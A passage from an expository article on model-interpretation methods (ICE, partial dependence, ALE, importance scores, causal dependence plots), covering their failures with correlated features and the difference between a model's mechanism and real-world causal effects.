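| −2 to −1 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The running total follows the parabola z²/2, shifted down by 2. So three ways of averaging the same model give a flat line, z² and z²/2, and all three are correct because they measure different things.

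| Curve for x₁ | Question it answers | Model returns x₂ | Model returns x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | How would this row's output change if only x₁ changed? | Flat lines | Straight lines with slope x₂ |
| Partial dependence | What would the average output be if every row had x₁ = z and kept its own x₂? | Flat | Flat |
| Conditional | What is the average output for rows that have x₁ = z? | z | z² |
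| ALE | What do small changes in x₁ add up to, if we measure each one on rows that are already near that value? | Flat | z²/2 |

None of these curves shows what would happen if raising x₁ *caused* x₂ to rise, which is the subject of causal dependence plots.

The ALE curves can be read as dividing the difference in output between real cases among the features. Between a case with both features at 0 and one with both at 2, the output rises from 0 to 4. The ALE curve for x₁ rises by 2 over that range, and by symmetry so does the curve for x₂. But the ALE curve for x₁ is a parabola, and no row's output follows a parabola when x₁ changes alone, since every ICE curve is straight.

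Grömping concludes that ALE plots are "defective" because part of the interaction between correlated features ends up in the curve for a single feature. In the formula with a correlation of −0.9, the slope of the ALE curve for x₂ falls from 0.86 at x₂ = 40 to 0.14 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of +0.9, the slope rises from 0.14 to 0.86, even though the formula is the same. Partial dependence has a slope of 0.5 in both cases.

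Apley and Zhu had already noticed this behaviour and defended it. According to Grömping, they argued that nobody should expect an interaction with a correlated feature to be separate from the main effect. Grömping replies that the same reasoning would excuse conditional plots too.

This comparison goes too far, because an ALE curve, unlike a conditional curve, can't slope if the model ignores the feature. Another feature can influence the ALE curve for x₁ only through an interaction that involves x₁. Grömping is right, though, that the bend comes from the data rather than the formula, and that someone could easily mistake it for a bend in how the model responds. Partial dependence has the same problem, since it also varies with the data, as it did for the two hospitals with different patients.

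In practice, the trained model's errors may matter more than this dispute. Grömping trained two random forests on 2,000 points from the formula with a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3 per cent of the variation in the training data. But over a grid that included the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a linear model with the interaction. For the worse forest, the partial dependence curve was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range, where most of the data lay, and dipped at the ends. Grömping acknowledges that ALE's flaw seems less pronounced in models like these, but still doubts that ALE always estimates something reasonable.

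### Shorter curves and smaller groups

Another repair draws each ICE curve only over values that are plausible for its row. In the model that returns x₂, this leaves four short, flat lines at heights of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Each correctly shows that changing x₁ does not affect the output. But an analyst who averages the lines present at each value of x₁ gets a rising staircase, which is the conditional curve again. Grömping therefore advises against averaging shortened curves, but someone glancing at the plot could still average them by eye.

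The analyst also has to decide which values are plausible, which requires estimating how the features vary together. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that this is difficult with many features. If two features are always exactly equal, the plausible part of each curve shrinks to a single point, which can't show how the prediction changes with the feature.

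Grömping suggests dividing the rows into groups by a correlated feature and drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each group, using only the values that occur in that group. In one example, a forest predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars. Engine size and horsepower have a correlation of about 0.9, so Grömping divided the cars into fifths by horsepower. Predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine size among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. A single curve would have hidden this difference and averaged in predictions for small engines with very high horsepower.

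Grouping rows doesn't correct the model's errors. For the worse of the two simulated forests, the x₂ curve for the quarter of rows with the lowest x₁ sloped slightly downwards. In the formula behind the data, the slope for x₂ is −0.5 + 0.1 × x₁, which is positive for more than 99 per cent of rows. The curve accurately showed an error in the forest's predictions.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) uses an algorithm to choose the groups. The algorithm looks for the feature and cut-off that make the ICE curves within each group most alike, then repeats the search inside each group. In Goldstein and colleagues' formula with cancelling slopes, a single split at X₃ = 0 would separate the rising and falling curves. But a search that makes one split at a time fails on the three-bit model, because splitting on a single bit doesn't make the curves more alike. Splitting also doesn't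 remove impossible cases unless the analyst shortens the curves too. For example, if the analyst varied pregnancy over both values in a group of only men, half the resulting cases would be pregnant men.

### Two features at a time

A two-feature partial dependence plot varies two features at once, averages over the others and draws the result as a surface. For the model that returns x₁ × x₂, this surface reproduces the model exactly. The plot removes the error caused by averaging over the partner feature, but makes extrapolation more obvious. If x₁ always equals x₂, only the diagonal of the surface has any data, so 90 of the 100 cells on a ten-by-ten grid are empty. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025), a paper about a software package for the statistical language R, presents a version that draws interactions only at points where there are observations.

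ALE has a two-feature version that measures how much one feature's effect changes when the other changes. If a model outputs x₁ × x₂, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2 when x₂ is 1, and from 2 to 4 when x₂ is 2. The interaction over this range is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 1 = 1. In an additive model it would be zero.

A two-feature ALE plot is easy to misread because it shows only the interaction. In Molnar's random forest for bicycle rentals, the plot is high for cold, humid weather. The model still predicts few rentals on such days, because cold and humidity each lower the prediction, but it predicts more than the two separate effects alone would give. Grömping adds that when features are correlated, the plot omits the part of the interaction already included in the single-feature ALE curves.

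Two-feature surfaces can also hide interactions among three features. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* uses the formula x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃), in which the features are independent and 1 + x₃ averages zero. Partial dependence on x₁ is flat, and so is the surface for x₁ and x₂. The surface for x₁ and x₃ reveals the effect, but with ten features an analyst would have 45 surfaces to inspect. For the model with three bits, every two-feature surface would be flat.

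### Importance scores

An analyst who mainly wants to know which features matter can use a score instead of a curve. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, define two such scores for models with independent inputs, based on the variance of the output:

first-order index = variance of the conditional curve / variance of the output

total index = average variance left when all the other inputs are fixed / variance of the output.

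In Goldstein and colleagues' formula, without the noise, X₂ and X₃ each have a first-order index of zero and a total index of 0.998. Both indices for X₁ are about 0.002. The total index therefore avoids the error caused by cancelling slopes. But it is a single number, so it doesn't show the direction or shape of an effect, or which features interact. Finding which features interact takes many more indices, and a full breakdown for ten inputs has 1,023 terms.

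Both indices become misleading when inputs are dependent. In the model that returns x₂, both features have a first-order index of 1, even though the model ignores x₁. Both features also have a total index of zero because x₂ can't vary once x₁ is fixed, even though the output depends entirely on x₂.

Less extreme dependence can also change the ranking. Zhu and Apley analyse models that add up three features, each with a variance of 1. For the model x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 × x₃, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, their formulas give a total effect of 0.19 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.25 for x₃. This ranks x₃ as the most important feature, even though its coefficient is half that of the others.

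Retraining without a feature gives a similar result. The analyst deletes a column, trains a new model and checks how much accuracy falls. This creates no impossible cases, and it is the right test for a hospital that wants to know whether it can stop taking a measurement. But if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, deleting either one does not reduce accuracy, and an analyst who concluded that neither matters could delete both and ruin the model. The analyst also learns little about the model already in use. A bank's loan model might rely heavily on an applicant's postcode, while a new model trained without postcodes might do just as well by using other columns.

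Zhu and Apley report that Hooker and colleagues prefer shuffling a feature only among similar rows to shuffling it among all rows. Shuffling among similar rows estimates the same quantity as retraining. Zhu and Apley argue that underestimating a feature's importance is as serious as extrapolating. Which error is worse depends on how the importance estimate is used. Underestimation does little harm when someone is choosing which data to collect, but it could be dangerous when they are checking what a model relies on.

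### Importance measures built on ALE

Zhu and Apley designed their own measures to avoid both errors. They define the importance of a feature's main effect as the variance of its ALE curve. In the three-feature example, this importance is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.25 for x₃, whatever the correlation.

A main effect can still miss interactions, because ALE averages the differences in prediction within each interval. A measure of total importance therefore keeps those differences separate. It takes one difference from each interval, plots their running total as a curve, and repeats this to produce a set of curves. Total importance is the variance of the values across all the curves. If the model is additive in the feature, the curves coincide and total importance equals the main effect. A larger gap between total importance and the main effect means stronger interactions.

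The ALE and SHAP importance measures were tested on 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 points from the formula x₁ + x₂² + noise, where x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal. The two features should have almost the same importance, about 0.29 and 0.30 as standard deviations. In the network where the ALE measures differed most, the values were 0.20 and 0.38. In the worst case for a version of SHAP that recombines rows, they were 0.69 and 0.005. All the networks were accurate on cross-validation, so the instability probably came from extrapolation.

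The new measures have weaknesses too. One way to link the differences is by size, smallest with smallest and so on. This exaggerates the importance of features in jagged models such as random forests, because random jumps accumulate. To avoid this, Zhu and Apley link differences from similar rows. When x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal, all the differences in a narrow interval are practically the same, so the measure shows no interaction even for x₁ × x₂.

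### Which input does the model use?

Asashiba and colleagues call a method pragmatically stable if it gives the same result for any two models that agree on all cases that can occur. They trained 50 networks in a simulation with the same formula as Zhu and Apley's. The partial dependence curves deviated from the true effects, while ALE curves and curves from their own method, maximum interpretation decomposition (MID), stayed close. MID finds the sum of simple terms that best matches the model's predictions on the data. If several sums match equally well, it uses the one with the smallest squared terms.

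Stability hides part of the mechanism. When x₁ always equals x₂, a model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ agree on every real case, even though they use different inputs.

| Slope of the curve for x₁ | Model returns x₁ | Model returns x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 0 |
| ALE | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 |
| MID | ½ | ½ |

The conditional curve and MID are stable here, so they can't show which input the program uses. Partial dependence and ALE can, because they query input combinations that never occur, though ALE needs to move only slightly away from the data. Methods that avoid such combinations entirely describe the pattern among real cases better but reveal less about the model.

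Even the methods that identify the right input don't show how the program uses it. The product x₁ × x₂ always equals

[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4.

A program could multiply two numbers directly, or it could look up the squares of their sum and difference in a table, subtract one from the other and divide by 4. Both give the same output for every input, so every curve, surface and index computed from their outputs is also the same. Retraining doesn't help either, because it replaces the program. These alternatives describe an existing model's behaviour better than a single average curve does, but they reveal no more about its mechanism.

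### Building a model out of curves

*Beyond Additive Decompositions* instead trains a model whose parts are curves. Its method, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), builds a prediction in stages. Each stage multiplies one positive curve per feature, does the same with a second set of curves, and subtracts the second product from the first.

In a product of this kind, partial dependence on a feature is that feature's own curve multiplied by a constant. The constant can be zero, which is why partial dependence on x₁ was flat for x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃). TSL prevents this by keeping every curve positive and plotting the two products separately. For data from that formula, its plots showed the x₁² shape that was missing from the ordinary partial dependence plot.

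ICE curves would also have shown it. The paper acknowledges that in this example they "reveal the hidden signal", since each is a multiple of x₁². If that holds for all possible rows, the model must be the product of x₁² and a function that doesn't involve x₁, just as parallel curves for all possible rows mean a model is additive. So ICE can reveal multiplicative structure too, at least in a simple case.

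Like an additive model, TSL comes closer to showing the mechanism, because the program evaluates the curves and combines them in a known way. But each curve can still be hard to interpret alone. In a model of Californian house prices, the first stage had high values at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying these values produced prices that were too high in some inland places, including desert, and the second stage subtracted the excess. Someone who looked only at the first stage would overestimate prices there.

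When features are dependent, different sets of curves can give the same predictions on all the data, so the paper warns against treating the fitted curves as the only possible ones. The curves show how one trained model computes its output, but another training run could produce a model that computes it differently.

TSL can also be less accurate than boosted trees. On the Californian data, its typical error was about 10 per cent larger than that of the best set of trees, although on some other data sets it did about as well or better. An analyst who has to explain a model that a bank or hospital already uses can't apply TSL to it directly. They could train a TSL model to imitate it, but the curves would then show the imitation's mechanism.

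## Mechanism in the model and mechanism in the world

When chemists ask about the mechanism behind a model of toxicity, they usually want to know how a chemical harms a fish, whereas researchers who study neural networks usually want to know how the program turns its inputs into a prediction. Both might ask for a "mechanistic interpretation" of the same model. One-feature curves make the two kinds of mechanism easy to confuse, because the horizontal axis shows something in the world, such as the duration of a treatment, while the vertical axis shows only the model's output.

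### A principle for models of chemicals

Regulators have to assess tens of thousands of chemicals but have test results for only some of them. For the rest, they can use a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), a model that predicts a chemical's effects from numbers, called descriptors, that summarise its structure or properties. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five things that should accompany such a model. The first four are a definition of what the model predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, the range of chemicals it applies to, and measures of how well it fits and predicts. The fifth is "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible" (OECD, 2004).

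The list covers the algorithm separately, so "mechanistic" clearly refers to something else. According to a note on the fifth principle, modellers should consider whether the descriptors could have a mechanistic association with the predicted effect, and document any such association. The note adds that a model may have several mechanistic interpretations, and that one with none can still be useful.

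OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) gives examples. One is a formula for how readily 25 related chemicals bind to papain, an enzyme:

log(1/K) = 1.03 × π + 0.57 × σ + 0.61 × MR + 3.8.

A higher value of 1/K means stronger binding. The descriptors measure how strongly a side group repels water (π), how strongly side groups pull electrons away from the rest of the molecule (σ), and how bulky another side group is (MR). The formula is linear, so each coefficient is the slope of an ICE curve. If σ rises by 1 and nothing else changes, predicted binding becomes about 3.7 times as strong. According to the guidance, this is because the enzyme, papain, binds these molecules with an electron-rich sulphur group, which should attract molecules that are short of electrons.

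Another formula predicts how strongly 88 chemicals cause mutations in bacteria. It includes two electron energies, one with a positive coefficient and one with a negative. The guidance suggests that chemicals with a high value of the first are easier to oxidise, which could turn them into active mutagens. For the second, it reports that "no simple explanation could be offered". Both terms are in the formula because they help it fit the data, and the fit alone doesn't show which of them reflects a real chemical process. The explanation of the first is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the chemists already knew the coefficient's sign when they looked for a reason.

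The best-supported example is a formula for the concentration of a chemical that kills half of a group of fathead minnows in 96 hours:

log(LC50) = −0.846 × log(Kow) − 1.39.

Kow measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. Each tenfold increase in Kow cuts the predicted lethal concentration to about a seventh. The modellers included only chemicals they believed to act by narcosis, in which molecules accumulate in the membranes of the fish's cells. Other researchers had established this mechanism in experiments on fish, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the slope of the line.

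The guidance distinguishes descriptors that modellers choose in advance for their expected role from those they choose for statistical fit and explain afterwards. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which regulators can use for any type of model, says modellers should indicate which they did. This is sensible, because an expectation formed before the fitting could have turned out to be wrong.

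None of this requires looking inside the program. The 2007 guidance notes that a neural network's architecture doesn't generally correspond in any obvious way to a chemical's mechanism of action.

### Reading chemistry from a plot

*A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms for Multi-Task Prediction* (2026) studies pectin extraction, using boosted trees to predict several outcomes. One is the degree of esterification, the share of pectin's acid groups that carry an ester group. Acid gradually removes these ester groups. A plot of SHAP values showed that longer treatment lowered the predicted degree of esterification. The paper concludes that longer treatment "leads to a decrease in the degree of esterification", and that the model "successfully 'learnt'" this kinetic feature of the process.

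The conclusion about treatment time is probably right, but the main reason to believe it is that chemists already knew that acid has this effect. The plot would also slope downwards if technicians had given longer treatments to raw materials whose pectin started with fewer ester groups, and the model's inputs did not adequately record the material.

The claim that the model learned the kinetics needs more evidence than a downward slope. Under the simplest kinetic law, the same fraction of the remaining ester groups disappears in each equal interval, so the degree of esterification might fall from 80 to 60 to 45 per cent. A fall from 80 to 60 to 40 per cent also slopes down, but it breaks that law. The researchers could test the claim by checking whether the model's predictions for a single raw material follow the right law, including at temperatures and durations that were not in the training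 data.

The paper also presents its SHAP analysis as a way to understand the model's "decision-making mechanism", so it treats the same kind of plot as evidence about both the tree-based model and the pectin.

*ToxLens* (2026) is more careful. Its model predicts several kinds of toxicity, and the researchers scored each atom in a molecule by its contribution to the prediction. They examined only ten test molecules for each kind of toxicity and say that this supports "within-model diagnostic analysis, not population-level mechanistic inference". For one molecule, the highlighted atoms overlapped across four kinds of toxicity. All four predictions use the same part of the network to encode the molecule, so the overlap could easily come from the network rather than from a common biological cause.

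### When partial dependence shows a real effect

In some conditions, a model's curve does show what would happen in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence has the same formula as back-door adjustment, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of a cause without an experiment. Let X be the input feature of interest, C all the other input features and Y the real outcome. Then

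PD(*v*) = average over C of *f*(*v*, C)

E[Y | do(X = *v*)] = average over C of E[Y | X = *v*, C].

E stands for the expected value, and do(X = *v*) means that someone sets X to *v* instead of observing that value. If the model's output *f*(*v*, C) equals the expected outcome for cases with those inputs, the two averages are equal.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

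| Risk of death | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| With the drug | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |

The drug helps both groups. But most of the patients who receive it are severe cases, so 33 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 18 per cent of untreated ones. A model with severity as an input can reproduce the table, and its partial dependence on the drug falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent. If severity is the only thing affecting both treatment and survival, this drop is the drug's true average effect. A model without that input can learn only the overall rates, so its partial dependence *rises* from 18 to 33 per cent. Both curves accurately describe their models.

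The back-door criterion sets out which other features C has to contain. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A back-door path is a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as drug ← severity → death. There are two conditions:

- C contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly.
- C blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

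Including severity blocks the path in the example. Zhao and Hastie say a causal reading requires a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to justify the causal diagram, and suitable graphs such as PDPs and ICE plots. Knowledge of the subject is the hardest to get, because people who collect data for prediction usually don't record or even consider everything that might influence both X and Y. Zhao and Hastie say the curves can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

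Zhao and Hastie apply their method to air pollution in the Boston housing data. They assume that pollution does not affect any of the other inputs, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these inputs block all the back-door paths. In all three of their models, predicted house prices hardly changed with nitrogen oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they dropped. The ICE curves from one of the models, a random forest, all dropped at the same place. Zhao and Hastie suggest that pollution may stand in for something the data don't include, rather than concluding that buyers react to a threshold.

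Good predictions alone don't establish the direction of an effect either. In a data set on cars, the same three kinds of model gave only small effects of acceleration on fuel economy, and the sign of the effect differed between models.

Some curves can't show a causal effect, however well the model predicts. Zhao and Hastie imagine a teacher who predicts how many hours students studied from their grades. The predictions may be good, but giving a student a few extra points would not change how long they had studied. Similarly, in the heart-disease model described earlier, hiding the ST depression in a patient's heart trace would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues rightly describe their curves as showing each variable's contribution to "the risk predictions".

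### Direct and total effects

Many inputs affect other inputs, which violates the first back-door condition. In the Boston data, house prices tend to be higher further from the city's employment centres, but Zhao and Hastie's ICE curves slope downwards with distance, most steeply very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that buyers prefer a shorter journey to work if everything else is equal, but that central districts may have drawbacks such as more crime. The ICE curves hold crime fixed, so they leave out any effect that distance has on price through crime.

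The effect of an input through all routes is called its total effect, and the part that doesn't pass through other inputs is its direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) shows how to draw both for any model. The analyst first writes a causal model of how each input responds to the others. The analyst then changes one input in a row, uses the causal model to update the inputs that the change affects, and runs the trained model on the altered row. Averaging the predictions over all rows gives the total effect curve.

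In their main example, parents' income P affects a school's funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries S:

F = 2 × P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise.

P is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, in arbitrary units. Suppose a model has learned the salary formula perfectly and returns F − P². For a row with P = 1 and F = 2.1, it predicts 2.1 − 1 = 1.1. An ICE curve keeps F at 2.1, so raising P to 1.5 lowers the prediction to 2.1 − 2.25 = −0.15. In a causal dependence plot, raising P also raises funding, F. This row's funding was 0.1 above the funding formula's value of 2, and the method keeps that difference, so F becomes 6.75 + 0.1 = 6.85. The prediction rises to 6.85 − 2.25 = 4.6.

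| | P = 0 | P = 0.5 | P = 1 | P = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence (direct) | 1.69 | 1.44 | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| Total dependence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

The total curve shows how predicted salaries would change if parents became richer. The partial dependence curve shows only the change that would occur if their children's schools received no extra money.

Loftus and colleagues prove that ICE curves and PDPs always show direct effects in this sense, whatever the causal model of the inputs. They stress that these are effects on the model's output, not necessarily on the real outcome. For example, they trained a random forest on data that followed the two formulas, and its partial dependence curve rose with income even though income's true direct effect on salary is negative. The forest probably got this wrong because funding follows income so closely that the data contain almost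 no cases in which one changes without the other.

The choice of curve also matters with real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of signalling molecules in human cells, and took the causal model from a published diagram of how these molecules affect one another. As the level of a protein called PKA rose, the partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots for another protein fell, but the total curve rose. If the diagram and the network are both right, a biologist who read the partial dependence curve as the effect of adding PKA to a cell would expect the other protein to change in the wrong direction.

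Those are big assumptions, and Loftus and colleagues show that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading plot. Analysts who are unsure can draw the curves under several causal models and see how far they differ. The causal model doesn't need to include the outcome, which makes it easier to specify. Some inputs can't be varied independently, so analysts have to specify how they change together. For example, a country's population can't change while its GDP and GDP per person both stay fixed.

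### A useful input that predicts nothing alone

Direct and total curves can even disagree about whether an input matters. Imagine weighing a cat by standing on the scales while holding it. The inputs are the combined weight, x₁, and the owner's own weight, x₂. If the cat weighs y and the owner weighs d, then

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d.

Suppose x₁ is the combined weight of a cat and its owner, x₂ is the owner's weight, and y is the cat's weight. The model *f* = x₁ − x₂ then gives y exactly. If heavy owners are no more likely than light ones to have heavy cats, x₂ alone is useless for predicting y, but subtracting it removes the owner's weight from x₁. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable.

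For a combined weight of 74 kg and an owner's weight x₂ of 70 kg, the model returns a cat's weight of 4 kg. Changing only x₂ to 71 kg gives 3 kg, and changing it to 75 kg gives −1 kg. Every ICE curve for x₂ has a slope of −1, and so does the partial dependence curve. This slope describes the model correctly but is wrong as a finding about cats, because owners who are 1 kg heavier don't have cats that are 1 kg lighter.

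The error comes from holding the combined weight fixed. Among pairs that weigh 74 kg together, a heavier owner must have a lighter cat, even though the two weights are unrelated in general. Adding inputs to a model therefore doesn't always make its curves safer to read causally. In a causal dependence plot, raising the owner's weight by 1 kg also raises the combined weight by 1 kg, and the total curve is flat. The conditional curve, which averages the predictions for real owners of each weight, is flat too.

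Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a noisier version of this problem. The outcome y is either −1 or 1, x₁ is y plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. The two noises have a correlation of *c* and standard deviations of *s*₁ and *s*₂. For the best possible classifier, the partial dependence curves are straight lines with these slopes:

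x₁: α

x₂: −α × *c* × *s*₁/*s*₂,

where α is a scaling factor. The slope for x₂ is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the slopes are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the input that predicts nothing alone has the slightly steeper curve.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. Partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP all fail this standard because they assign importance to the suppressor, while conditional curves meet it. Wilming and colleagues worry that people will naturally assume an "important" feature is related to the outcome, and that a pathologist, for example, could form false beliefs about a disease. They acknowledge that their example is linear and that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome.

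There is still a good case for showing the suppressor. Zhao and Hastie describe another notion of importance, in which we take the model at face value and call an input important if it has a big impact on the output. By that standard, the owner's weight matters as much as the combined weight. If someone records a 70 kg owner as 75 kg, the cat's predicted weight is 5 kg too low. A vet who saw only the flat conditional curve might never think to check that entry. A loan applicant also has an interest in knowing that a bank's model uses some fact about them, whether or not that fact alone predicts who repays.

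Treating x₂ as irrelevant to y also goes too far. Once we know the combined weight, we can subtract the owner's weight to find exactly what the cat weighs. So we should show the suppressor's curve, but label it as the model's response to x₂ when the other inputs stay fixed, not as the effect of x₂ on y.

### Outputs, computation and the world

Someone could draw three different claims from the curve for the owner's weight. One is that the predicted weight falls by 1 kg for each extra kilogram of x₂ if x₁ stays the same. This claim is about the model's outputs, so more queries are enough to check it. A claim about typical cases, though, also requires data on which combinations of inputs occur.

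The statement that the program subtracts x₂ from x₁ is a claim about its internal computation. The curve fits this claim, but a program that calculates (x₁² − x₂²) / (x₁ + x₂) gives the same result as subtraction for all positive weights. Finding out which calculation takes place usually requires reading the program or, in a neural network, altering the parts involved and checking that the output changes as it should under the proposed mechanism.

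The claim that heavier owners have lighter cats is about the world, so querying the program more or understanding it perfectly could not support it. As Hu and colleagues argue, even a mechanism that researchers find inside a model is only a hypothesis about the world until independent evidence supports it. That evidence could be a causal diagram that experts have good reason to accept, along with data on the common causes it shows. An experiment is usually better evidence. If the hospital gave the drug to patients at random, about 22.5 per cent of the treated patients and 30 per cent of the others would die, and the doctors could learn this without recording severity or training a model.
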